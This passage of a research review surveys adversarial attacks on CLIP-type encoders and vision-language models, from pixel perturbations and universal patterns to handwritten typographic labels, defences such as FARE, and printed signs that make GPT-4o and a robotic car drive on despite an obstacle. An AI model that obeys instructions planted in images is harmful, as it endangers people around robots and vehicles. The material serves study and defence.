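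| Changes of up to 1/255, target label | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| Changes of up to 4/255, target label | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| Changes of up to 16/255, target label | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |

Even the smallest change, one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, made the picture match the wrong label twice as well as real pictures match their correct labels.

The same perturbations also misled systems that were not used to design them. BindDiffusion generates a new picture from an ImageBind embedding. A separate classifier recognised the attacker's label in 64% of the pictures generated from attacked inputs, but recognised the true label in only 42% of those generated from unaltered inputs. PandaGPT, which describes embeddings in words, was given thermal pictures altered to match the text "A criminal with a gun" in the embedding space. A language model classified about two thirds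 of the resulting descriptions as mentioning something unsafe, compared with none for the unaltered pictures.

Altered sound recordings made ImageBind retrieve the attacker's chosen caption 99% of the time, even with a moderate limit on how much each recording could be changed. ImageBind's training included no pairs of sound and text. The model can compare the two only because it learned to match each with images, so an attacker can exploit a link it was not directly trained to make.

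Zhang and colleagues call this a new class of attacks that earlier embeddings did not allow, much as OpenAI did for the handwritten label. The optimisation is old, but the choice of target and the number of systems one perturbation can reach are new. The attack had limited effect on an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which still gave 77% of the attacked pictures their true label, down from 85% before the attack, and gave none of them the attacker's label.

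### Why an attacked picture can match better than a real one

CLIP-type encoders place images and texts in separate regions of their shared space. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this separation the modality gap and traced it to two causes. First, an untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, so the two encoders start in different cones. Second, contrastive training keeps a certain distance between them.

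Others disagree about the cause. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes an idealised experiment in which a gap remained after training even without the separate cones and other suspected factors, and attributes the gap to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including too little training and biased data. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as pronounced in many models of this kind.

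The contrastive loss provides little incentive to close the gap between image and text embeddings, because an image's own caption can beat the others without a high cosine similarity. With CLIP's scale of 100, a caption with a cosine of 0.3 beats one with a cosine of 0.1 by e²⁰ to 1, or about 485 million to 1. Raising the first cosine to 0.9 would hardly reduce the loss.

A simple model shows what this means for an attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every picture has the embedding 0.8m + 0.6u, where m is a direction common to all pictures and u stands for what the picture shows. Every text has the embedding 0.8n + 0.6w, where n is common to all texts and w stands for what the text is about. All four directions have length 1, and m and n are at right angles to each other and to u and w. The cosine between a picture and a text is then

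0.6 · 0.6 · (u · w) = 0.36 (u · w)

Even if the two have identical content, their cosine is only 0.36. Real pictures cannot exceed this value, because they all contain the same large share of m.

An attacked picture can have a component along m smaller than the usual 0.8. In this model, if its embedding has a cosine of 0.96 to some text, that component is at most √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28. The perturbation has moved the embedding out of the region where pictures normally lie and in among the texts.

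An embedding like that should be easy to detect, since no real picture has one, but an attacker can stop before reaching it. When Zhang and colleagues attacked ImageBind using only its outputs to queries, 98% of the attacks on zero-shot classification succeeded with an average cosine of 0.26, slightly below that of real pairs. Attacks on image generation succeeded less often. Almost none of the generated pictures showed the target at a cosine of 0.26, and 38% did at 0.37.

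Closing the modality gap would therefore not stop attacks on classification, which depend on the difference between two cosine similarities, not on how high they are. It could also hurt performance, as two attempts to narrow the gap after training showed, according to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*.

### Whether shared embeddings are easier to fool

Attackers with access to the weights almost always succeed against undefended networks, whether CLIP-type encoders or ordinary classifiers, so a success rate of 100% does not show that CLIP-type encoders are weaker. A comparison needs a harder attack, such as the one Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) used in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*. They changed at most 16 pixels of a picture, by any amount, and let an evolutionary search choose the pixels and colours using only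 the model's output probabilities, with up to 30,000 queries per picture.

The researchers tested four models that match pictures with text and two classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. They attacked each model on 100 pictures it had classified correctly. The last column gives the share of these pictures that received the attacker's chosen label under the most successful arrangement of 16 pixels.

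| Model | Type | Accuracy on ImageNet | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | Image-text | 54% | 74% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Image-text | 56% | 68% |
| GroupViT | Image-text | 32% | Over 55% |
| AltCLIP | Image-text | 70% | Almost 50% |
| ResNet-50 | Classifier | 81% | At most 45% |
| VAN-base | Classifier | 80% | 25% |

When any wrong answer counted as a success, a four-by-four block of pixels covering less than 0.02% of the image fooled ALIGN 99% of the time.

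Both classifiers did better than all four image-text models, but the shared embedding may not be the reason. Botocan and colleagues point out that the classifiers had trained on exactly these 1,000 categories, while the other models used zero-shot classification. An accurate classifier probably also gives the correct label a wider lead over the others on the pictures it gets right. The six networks differ in design, and with 100 pictures each, the difference between AltCLIP and ResNet-50 could be due to chance. Attacking the same CLIP encoder once with text labels and once with a trained linear probe would show how much of the weakness comes from the labels.

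### How far a perturbation carries

Zhang and colleagues found that their perturbations transferred well between encoders with the same kind of image network (88% to 100%) but hardly at all between a vision transformer and a ResNet (0% to 1%). Designing one perturbation on both kinds of network at once raised the success rate to 100% on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP. Both models are closely related to CLIP, however. ImageBind's image network started from CLIP's, and the AudioCLIP figure is for a partly trained version because the attack did not transfer to the fully trained one.

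On Titan, a commercial encoder from Amazon whose design is secret, only 3% of the perturbations worked directly. Using them as the starting point for a query-based search raised the success rate to 42%, at a cost of about $108 per 100 pictures. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023) had earlier also reported poor transfer, with attacks that were strong on one image-text model losing much of their strength on others.

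Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, got much further by using many more encoders. They looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker can add to any picture. It minimises

E over pictures x and encoders f of [ cos(f(x + δ), f(x)) ]

and so moves every picture away from its own original embedding. No pixel changes by more than 12/255. Using up to 64 encoders at every step would be slow, so at each step the method picks a quarter of them with a score

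Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where Rᵢ is a running average of the loss on encoder i, nᵢ is how often the method has picked that encoder, and n is the total number of picks. A high loss means that the pattern does not yet fool the encoder. The second term favours encoders that the method has rarely tried.

The researchers tested the pattern on nine encoders they had not used to design it. They measured success as the share of the original performance lost, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%.

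| Pattern | Zero-shot classification, eight picture sets | Finding the caption for a picture | Finding the picture for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed on three ImageNet classifiers (earlier method) | 50.8% | 42.5% | 34.1% |
| Best earlier pattern designed on CLIP | 51.6% | 43.8% | 35.7% |
| Huang and colleagues, one encoder | 48.4% | 42.3% | 34.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, 16 encoders | 69.2% | 63.7% | 58.8% |
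| Huang and colleagues, 64 encoders | 75.6% | 71.8% | 65.8% |

The number of encoders made most of the difference. Choosing 16 encoders at random still gave 66.9%. In the first row, a pattern designed on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which were trained without captions, harmed CLIP-type encoders about as much as patterns designed on CLIP itself. This fits the view that CLIP has a weakness that earlier image classifiers already had.

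The patterns often looked like buildings mixed with nonsense lettering, but CLIP's labels for the pictures did not match this. Its most common label was "cheese factory" on a set of scenes and "ship" on CIFAR-10. When Huang and colleagues used encoders trained on aerial photographs instead, the patterns resembled aerial photographs. The patterns that work against an encoder therefore seem to depend on its training pictures. Nobody appears to have checked whether the lettering acts through CLIP's text heads.

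There is better evidence that optimised patches use writing. Iablochnikov and Rogachev (2024), in *Attacks on Multimodal Models*, optimised square patches on one CLIP encoder and found that phrases resembling the target label appeared in them. A patch aimed at "cake" worked on 81% of pictures for that encoder. For SigLIP it worked on only 21%, while an ordinary picture of a cake in the same place worked on 15%, so almost none of the benefit of optimisation carried over for this target.

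### What the systems built on an encoder inherit

An attack designed for one vision-language model can also work on another that has the same image encoder but a different language model. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested this with OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, which share a CLIP encoder, and scored their captions by agreement with captions written by people. Images designed to fool OpenFlamingo, with changes of up to 4/255, lowered LLaVA's score from 115.5 to 25.5. Images designed to fool LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3.

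*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) also describes an attack that computes gradients only through the image encoder but still misleads the complete model. The paper leaves transfer between different vision-language models to future work.

An argument by Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, helps to explain why a common encoder matters. Suppose one network computes its output as w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation. A second network gives the same output for every picture but uses a rotated representation. Any change to the pixels affects both equally. If an attacker instead adds the most damaging change directly to the first network's representation, and then makes the same change in the second, the ratio of the two effects averages zero. Its typical size is

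√(2 / (πH))

where H is the number of dimensions. For 512 dimensions this is 0.035, so the second network suffers about 3.5% of the damage, and half the time the change even helps it. In a test on ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights, attacks on pixels transferred and attacks on internal activations mostly did not. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA avoid this problem for the attacker, because the encoder they share gives both the same damaged representation.

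The parts of a system after the image encoder still affect how much an attack harms it. The universal pattern from 64 encoders lowered OpenFlamingo's caption score by 53% but LLaVA's by only 30%, although both use the same encoder. It lowered BLIP2's score by 64% and MiniGPT-4's by 29%, although their encoders are similar.

Making a model give a chosen output is harder than just making its output wrong. Huang and colleagues also designed patterns aimed at ten different sentences. In one example, the target was a great white shark flying over a bridge, and LLaVA described a city skyline as "A shark is flying over a city". Across all ten targets, though, captions from the four vision-language models scored only 11 to 18 out of 100 for overlap with the intended sentence. When the target sentence was used to search 3,900 pictures, the altered picture ranked about 168th on average, which is far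 above chance but would rarely put it on the first page of results. An attacker with the encoder's weights does much better. Schlarmann and colleagues made LLaVA produce one of six chosen sentences word for word in all 150 attempts, with changes of only 2/255.

### Training the encoder on attacked pictures

A possible defence is to clean a picture before it reaches the encoder. JPEG compression lowered the success rate of Zhang and colleagues' attacks on ImageBind from 100% to 5%, but the rate rose to 88% when they included an approximation of JPEG in the optimisation. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, instead rebuild each picture several times with a generative model and combine the results. They report attack success rates near zero on ImageBind, but the JPEG result suggests that such figures can depend on whether the attacker knew about the cleaning.

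The other approach is adversarial fine-tuning, which continues the encoder's training on attacked pictures. Mao and colleagues introduced the first version for CLIP, called TeCoA, in 2022. If s(k, z) is the cosine between picture z and the text for ImageNet category k, and y is the true category, the loss is

max over z within ε of x of −log [ exp(s(y, z)) / Σₖ exp(s(k, z)) ]

TeCoA keeps the text in the adversarial training loss to preserve the match between images and text. An inner loop searches for the perturbation that makes this loss largest, and an outer loop adjusts the image network to reduce it. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), standard adversarial training had broken that match and destroyed CLIP's zero-shot ability as a result.

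Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with this. The loss protects only the match with ImageNet's category names, so other concepts may become distorted. It also depends only on the direction of the embedding, while many vision-language models use its length as well. Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor text. Its loss is

max over z within ε of x of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ is the network in training and φ₀ is the original one. This is feature matching turned into a defence, since the training pulls the embedding of every attacked picture back to where the original encoder put the clean one. If the new embedding stays close to the old one, the cosines with all texts must stay close too. The change in any cosine is at most

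2 ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / ‖φ₀(x)‖

For example, if the original embedding has length 10 and the new one is 0.1 away, no cosine can change by more than 0.02.

Both methods used ImageNet images, and two passes through those images took about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training. The table gives average accuracy on 13 other image datasets. The number after each name is the largest pixel change used in training, in units of 1/255.

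| Encoder | Clean pictures | Attacks up to 2/255 | Attacks up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE's advantage is mainly on clean pictures. Its small lead under the strongest attack comes from a medical set with only two categories, where all the encoders were close to chance even without an attack. Without that set, FARE and TeCoA both average about 31%. The averages also hide large losses. For example, accuracy on satellite pictures falls from 62.6% to 18.3% with the stronger version of FARE.

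Vision-language models benefit from FARE without further training. With the stronger FARE encoder, LLaVA never produced the attacker's exact sentence, even with pixel changes of 4/255. Attack images designed on the original encoder also failed. However, the stronger FARE encoder lowered LLaVA's average score on clean images from 76.2 to 65.0 across four tests of captioning and question answering.

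Later methods mostly bring text back into the training. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses higher-quality text as a guide, and *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the original text encoder to limit how far each image's representation may drift. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports accuracy under attack 23.84% above FARE's, with clean accuracy 3.41% below it. Its tests include attacks limited to 1/255, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues allowed 2/255 and 4/255, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Without a common test, it is hard to say which method is now best.

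### Whether hardened encoders resist misleading text

Resistance to small pixel changes does not carry over to every other kind of change. Huang and colleagues attacked the weaker versions of FARE and TeCoA with three universal patterns. The first is limited in how much it can change each pixel, as in training. The second is limited in the overall size of the change, so it can change some pixels more. The third is a visible patch.

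| Attack | Performance lost, FARE | Performance lost, TeCoA |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each pixel | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Limit on overall size | 58.3% | 27.0% |
| Visible patch | 96.2% | 95.8% |

Undefended encoders lost 96.0% to the patch, so the hardening gave no protection against it. The researchers penalized large patches instead of fixing their size, and they set the penalty lowest for the patches designed on the most encoders. A patch with a strict size limit might do less damage.

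A handwritten label is more like a patch than a faint perturbation, because it changes a few pixels by a large amount. That suggests labels would still cause errors in hardened encoders, but no one seems to have published a test of FARE or TeCoA on misleading text.

FARE's loss is another reason to expect little protection, because it treats the original encoder's embedding of an unperturbed picture as correct. CLIP uses that embedding when it misclassifies an apple with an "iPod" label as an iPod, so the more closely FARE preserves the original embeddings, the more closely it should reproduce the error.

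On the other hand, hardening seems to make encoders worse at reading. With the stronger FARE encoder, LLaVA's score on questions about text in pictures fell by about a quarter, from 37.1 to 27.6, while its score on general questions fell by 8%. With the stronger TeCoA encoder, the scores fell by 44% and 15%. An encoder that reads badly may be harder to mislead with words, as the experiments with switched-off text heads showed. But the lower scores may instead reflect a loss of fine detail of every kind. Schlarmann and colleagues have published their encoders, so anyone could test them on the existing photographs of objects with misleading notes.

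## Whether the weakness fades with better data and larger models

OpenAI tested its handwritten labels only on CLIP encoders it had trained itself. Other groups have since trained similar encoders on other collections of web pictures, and developers have attached image encoders to far larger language models. On one set of photographs with misleading text, error rates across these systems range from about 3% to 68%. This range suggests that learning about pictures from language does not by itself determine how vulnerable a network is, and the differences between systems give some idea of the cause.

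### A test with handwritten notes

The photographs come from *SCAM*, the largest test of typographic attacks on real scenes. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues wrote words on sticky notes, placed each note beside an unrelated object, and took 1,162 pictures in homes, shops and streets. The pictures show 660 kinds of object and 206 words, including some relevant to self-driving cars, such as "no left turn".

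Each photograph has two altered copies. In the clean copy, the researchers covered the writing with the colour of the note. In the other, they put the same word back in a computer font. The clean copy still contains the sticky note, so any difference between it and the original comes from the word.

They gave each encoder two labels, the object and the written word, and recorded which had the higher cosine similarity with the picture. Across 99 CLIP-type encoders, handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and words in a computer font lowered it by 36. Among encoders that did well on the clean copies, the handwritten and computer-font versions had the same outcome for about 85% of pictures, so experiments with digitally added text are a reasonable guide to real attacks.

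OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336, a version of CLIP that takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels, chose the object in only 33.85% of the photographs with notes, although it was right on 99.22% of the clean copies. Guessing between the two labels would be right about half the time, so a score this low means that the encoder read the notes and systematically chose the word instead, in about 769 of the 1,162 pictures. Eight of the nine encoders that OpenAI trained scored below 50%, and none of the other 90 did.

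Larger encoders were not reliably better. Of six vision transformers trained on LAION-2B, one of the two smallest did best (74.68%) and the largest came second (70.89%). Image patch size seems to matter more. ViT-B-32 and ViT-B-16 differ mainly in their patches, which are 32 and 16 pixels wide. The version with larger patches scored higher with both OpenAI's training data (60.81% versus 39.71%) and LAION-2B (74.68% versus 69.16%), probably because small patches make handwriting easier to read.

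### What encoders learn from web captions

Training data made a larger difference than model size. These results are for ViT-B-16 trained on different collections. CommonPool is a large set of captioned web pictures that researchers use to compare ways of selecting training data.

| Training data | Clean copies | Handwritten notes |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, captions related to ImageNet categories | 98.36% | 91.82% |
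| CommonPool, unfiltered | 98.02% | 88.72% |
| CommonPool, selected by CLIP score | 98.54% | 71.15% |
| LAION-2B | 98.71% | 69.16% |
| OpenAI's own collection | 97.59% | 39.71% |

Developers often filter web data by CLIP score. They use an existing CLIP model to compute the cosine similarity between each picture and its caption, and keep only the pairs that score well. Here this filtering lowered accuracy on the handwritten notes by more than 17 points. Accuracy also fell with the larger ViT-L-14 and a bigger pool, from 74.68% to 57.62%, although both encoders scored 99.48% on the clean copies. Westerhoff and colleagues point out that the filter used OpenAI's ViT-L-14, which is itself easily misled by text.

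In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) explain how a CLIP model could pass this weakness on. They ran text-recognition software on nearly two billion pictures from LAION-2B and found writing in 54.6% of them. About 15% of the words in the captions also appeared in the picture, or 30% allowing for small spelling differences. They call a caption that repeats visible text a parrot caption.

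CLIP gives high scores to pictures paired with captions that repeat the text in them. For pictures with text, the average cosine similarity between picture and caption was 0.336. When Lin and colleagues erased the words that also appeared in the caption, it fell to 0.299. Erasing randomly chosen areas, with shapes taken from the text in other pictures, lowered it only to 0.334, so damage to the picture does not explain the drop.

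LAION's developers discarded image-caption pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a mug scores 0.26 with the caption "blue mug", and a poster with the words "summer sale" scores 0.34 with the caption "summer sale". The filter keeps the poster and discards the mug. As a result, a larger share of the next encoder's training pairs can be matched just by reading the text in the image.

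To test how writing in images affects training, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on subsets of LAION-2B. A ResNet-50 trained on 12 million random image-caption pairs classified 36.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly. With the same number of pairs, accuracy was 40.9% when none of the training images contained writing and 12.9% when all of them did.

A smaller experiment suggests that the repetition causes most of the loss in accuracy. Lin and colleagues trained the same network on three million pictures that all contained writing, none of which was repeated in the captions. Its accuracy was 19.3%, close to the 20.4% for random pairs. When every word of the caption appeared in the picture, accuracy fell to 1.2%. An encoder can match such pairs without learning what any object looks like. This is good evidence that CLIP learns a shortcut based on spelling, which OpenAI's explanation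 doesn't require.

### Encoders that resist text because they recognise little

An encoder can resist misleading text because it has learned very little, so the high scores for CommonPool are not necessarily evidence of a remedy. *SCAM* includes 13 encoders trained on small or medium-sized collections, and none lost more than one percentage point of accuracy when handwritten notes were added. One, trained on the unfiltered medium pool, scored 88.11% on the clean copies and 89.84% with the notes. According to Lin and colleagues, an encoder trained on this pool classifies only 17.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Excluding the 13 encoders raises the average fall in accuracy from 26 points to about 30.

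The unfiltered large pool has the same problem to a lesser degree. The problem doesn't show on the clean copies because choosing between "clock" and "taxi" is easy, easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The table's third column gives the average cosine similarity between a picture of a printed word and the same word as text, which Lin and colleagues use to measure how well an encoder spots text.

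| Encoder | Training pairs | Cosine for printed words | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered large pool | 1.28 billion | 0.338 | 45.9% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | 0.317 | 63.3% |
| OpenCLIP, LAION-2B | 2 billion | 0.368 | 66.6% |
| Lin and colleagues, pictures without text | 107 million | 0.163 | 52.6% |

The encoder that scored 88.72% on the handwritten notes is thus much worse at recognising objects than CLIP. Part of the range from 69% to 92% in *SCAM* probably reflects how much the encoders had learned. The results for DataComp, a filtered selection from CommonPool, are consistent with this. ViT-B-16 scored 80.10% on the notes after training on the large version and 68.39% after training on the extra-large one. *SCAM* gives no ImageNet scores for the encoders trained with and without selection by CLIP score, so the selected pairs may have produced an encoder that was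 better at everything, including reading.

The cosines for printed words also predict vulnerability poorly. OpenCLIP has a higher cosine than OpenAI's CLIP, but handwritten notes fool it far less often. An encoder may recognise a word well and still represent the object strongly enough for the right label to score highest. Cosines from separately trained encoders may also not be comparable, since their typical ranges can differ.

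Lin and colleagues got a more encouraging result with their own encoder. They removed every picture in which their software detected text and trained on 107 million high-quality pairs from the rest. The encoder responded about half as strongly to printed words as CLIP did. On ImageNet, it beat an encoder trained on the unfiltered pool, despite using about a twelfth of the data. It was still well behind CLIP, but it had trained on only about a quarter as many pairs.

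SigLIP encoders, which use a different training loss and Google's WebLI collection, combine both strengths best. They scored between 80.96% and 89.66% on the handwritten notes and above 99% on the clean copies. They are also capable enough to serve as the image encoder in OpenVLA, a model that controls robots. Because the data and the loss changed together, the results can't be attributed to either one alone. When SigLIP and CLIP models were trained on another shared collection, SigLIP scored 75.80% and CLIP scored 69.04%.

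Removing text from the training data can make a model worse at reading. When Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, an image-text model that can answer questions, on three million pictures without text, it scored 13.65% on questions that require reading. It scored 15.36% with random pictures and 19.05% with pictures that all contained text. The order was reversed on general questions, but the scores differed by only about two points. A developer who needs the model to read signs may prefer to keep the text and solve the problem later in the system.

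### Why a larger language model helps

Vision-language models offer such a later stage. Westerhoff and colleagues showed them the same photographs and asked what entity each one depicted, with the object and the written word as the only two answer choices.

| Model | Clean copies | Handwritten notes |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.50% | 58.43% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.88% | 58.00% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 98.97% | 84.85% |
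| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.24% | 58.05% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.14% | 52.02% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.42% | 81.67% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.88% | 71.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% |

The number after each model's name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the sizes of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which are presumably much larger than the open models in the table. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and no scores on this test seem to be available for the closed models of 2026.

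LLaVA is the most informative case because all three versions use ViT-L-14-336, the encoder that scored 33.85% on its own. The largest version identified the object in 84.85% of the same photographs. The encoder's output must therefore still contain enough information to recognise most of the objects, even though zero-shot classification with it usually returns the written word.

Zero-shot classification reduces an image of a clock and a note with the word "taxi" to a single embedding, but a language model that receives a vector for each patch can represent both and use the question to decide which to report. From the same vectors, it would be able to answer "clock" if the user asked what the object was and "taxi" if the user asked what was written on the note. A better language model is presumably better at distinguishing the object from the text and at working out which one the user means.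 This explanation fits the scores, but *SCAM* does not test it directly.

Such a system can become better at both reading text and resisting its influence. The largest LLaVA model also scored highest on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures, with 69.3% against 63.8% for one of the 7B versions. By contrast, switching off an encoder's text heads reduces its ability to read.

Size alone does not explain the gains. LLaVA did no better with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion, and its 34B version uses a different language model, Yi instead of Vicuna. Gemma 3 got worse between 4B and 12B before improving sharply at 27B. Llama 3.2 Vision 90B did worse than LLaVA 34B. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) tested four earlier models and similarly found that the more powerful ones were less easily distracted by text but still vulnerable.

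More recent tests also show no consistent benefit from size. For their 2026 study of defences, Liu and colleagues measured several undefended models from 2025 on the attacked questions in RIO-Bench. Qwen3-VL answered 63.0% correctly with 4 billion parameters, 70.1% with 8 billion and 65.0% with 30 billion, though the largest version uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each word. InternVL3.5's accuracy fell from 58.2% at 8 billion parameters to 53.1% at 14 billion, while Gemma 3's rose from 44.4% at 4 billion to 48.2% at 12 billion. Open models of moderate size remain vulnerable, and small increases in size do not remove the vulnerability.

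Replacing the encoder did not help either. Westerhoff and colleagues retrained LLaVA 1.5 7B with an encoder that had scored 74.76% on its own, compared with 33.85% for the original encoder. The new model scored 45.48% on the handwritten notes, below the original model's 54.69%. It also did worse on the clean copies, so the notes lowered both models' scores by about the same amount, 44 and 42 points. The researchers tried only one replacement and did not tune the training, but the result makes sense if the patch vectors contain the writing with either encoder. An encoder's resistance to text apparently need not carry over to the models built on it, even though a pixel attack can.

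Adding the sentence "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made little difference. A model may be able to follow this instruction in principle but still be unable to identify which of its evidence came from text in the image.

### Text that looks like an answer

If a language model uses the question to select what matters in a picture, text added to the picture should do more harm when it seems to answer the question. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested this in *QuISE* on Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Attacking 600 pictures with added text lowered the models' average accuracy from 88.9% to 57.1%. Changing the look of the text, such as by blurring or rotating it, raised accuracy to 64.6%, while removing or changing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%. The gap suggests that the models were mainly following the words' meaning.

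In a larger experiment with 1,810 picture-question pairs, Lu and colleagues replaced the misleading text with four kinds of text, which differed in whether they were relevant to the question and whether they fitted the picture. If the question is about the colour of a cloth, for instance, any colour word is relevant, but only the right one fits the picture. When the text was relevant, accuracy was 10 to 12 points higher if it also fitted the picture. When the text was irrelevant, accuracy was close to that on clean pictures and hardly depended on whether the text fitted.

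These models therefore already ignore much of the text in images. They make errors when the text resembles an answer and they give it more weight than the rest of the picture. *Read or Ignore?* (2025), which introduced RIO-Bench, likewise reports that vision-language models can read text but tend to rely on it too much. This also affects how to interpret *SCAM*, because its question lists the written word as one of two possible answers, making the word directly relevant. A model might make fewer errors if the question were open-ended.

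Lu and colleagues used their finding to build a defence that does not need access to the model's weights. The system finds text in the picture that might influence the answer and makes two copies of the picture, replacing that text with different irrelevant words in each. If the model gives the same valid answer for both copies, the system uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer for the original picture, which protects answers that depend on the text. Across four models, the defence corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors caused by the attacks and spoiled 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that had been right despite the attack.

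Another option is to give the instruction to the encoder as well. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that embeds the same picture differently depending on whether a prompt directs it to the object or to the text. Prompting it to ignore the text made it more resistant to misleading labels.

The handwritten notes lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by less than three points, although it presumably represents ideas at least as abstractly as CLIP. This doesn't fit a simple version of OpenAI's view, in which greater abstraction makes a system easier to fool with words. How a system turns its representation into an answer seems to matter at least as much as how abstract the representation is.

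### A robot that picks up the wrong thing

A model that recognises the clock despite the note can still be vulnerable to text. If someone writes "turn left" on a sign, a driving system may identify the sign, the road and the people correctly and then turn left because of the sign. Unlike mistaking text for an object, this is a failure to judge whose instructions to follow, so better perception may not prevent it.

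In *Not What You Asked For* (May 2026), Iranmanesh and Liu studied the failure of perception in a simulated robot that fetches household objects. The robot looks for a requested object, picks it up, carries it to another place and puts it down. The researchers placed a sticker bearing the object's name along the robot's route, closer to its starting point than the real object.

The robot's original detector does not respond to written words, so the attack would have failed. The researchers therefore added CLIP to represent robots that rely on an image-text encoder. The detector still located objects, but CLIP compared each object with the name of the requested one. If the cosine similarity exceeded 0.28, CLIP's label replaced the detector's.

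They chose this threshold from scores measured without an attack, where the requested objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. A sticker with the right name could score as high as the object, so no threshold would have let the robot find the object and ignore the sticker.

Without stickers, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 tasks. In another 49, it failed only when putting the object down. The researchers tested the sticker on these 59 tasks, because a failure in any of the others could have been caused by the robot's own limitations. With the sticker, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 tasks, or 67.8%. It picked up the sticker in 37 of them. In the other three, the sticker was partly hidden behind a knife, and the robot picked up the knife.

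The robot also stores the labels in a three-dimensional map of its surroundings. In several tasks it labelled the sticker as the requested object, explored elsewhere, then returned to the stored position to pick it up without checking the label again. In seven tasks it carried the wrong thing to the destination and put it down. In the 19 unsuccessful attacks, CLIP never gave the sticker a high enough score, usually because the robot saw it at a bad angle or partly covered.

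The experiment shows how one classification error can cause a physical mistake, but 67.8% is not an estimate for real household robots. The researchers installed the vulnerable component themselves, chose favourable positions for the stickers, and used the small share of tasks in which the robot worked fairly well. However, they also misled EmbCLIP, an existing navigation system that uses CLIP. They suggest requiring views from several angles before the robot stores a label, distrusting labels when an object has writing on it, and checking the object again just before picking it up. This last check would help only if the new view did not contain the same readable sticker.

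### A car that obeys a sign

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, studied text that acts as an instruction. They tested GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5 8B in three roles: choosing a safe roof for a drone's emergency landing, choosing a car's next action, and checking whether a drone had found the right vehicle. The attacker could only put a sign in the camera's view. An automated search tried short messages and then adjusted how the signs looked, using only the target model's answers.

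With GPT-4o, the signs produced the attacker's chosen answer in 81.8% of the driving pictures and 72.8% of the landing pictures used in the search. (The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives 68.1% for landing, unlike the current version of the paper.) The signs also worked in pictures not used in the search, as this table shows.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
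|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding a vehicle | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The researchers then placed printed signs in front of a small robotic car while another vehicle blocked its way. GPT-4o decided to drive on in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle, and 92.5% with a sign beside it. InternVL's rate rose from 17.4% without a sign to 54.3% with one on the vehicle and 42.1% with one beside it.

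When there was no sign, GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes than InternVL, but it followed the signs more often. Burbano and colleagues think this is because it reads text better. GPT-4o was also the best model in *SCAM*, where it almost always told the object from the written word. The tasks and attacks are too different for a close comparison, but a model can evidently handle one attack very well and the other badly. Westerhoff and colleagues mention a related 2024 finding by Kimura and others that models with better text recognition were more susceptible. That work also used instructions in pictures, not misleading labels.

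GPT-4o's explanations suggest that it perceived the scene correctly. In the test with the robotic car, it mentioned the other vehicle and the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think moving forward was safe. Such explanations may not reveal how a model reached its decision, but they show that it had information about the danger.

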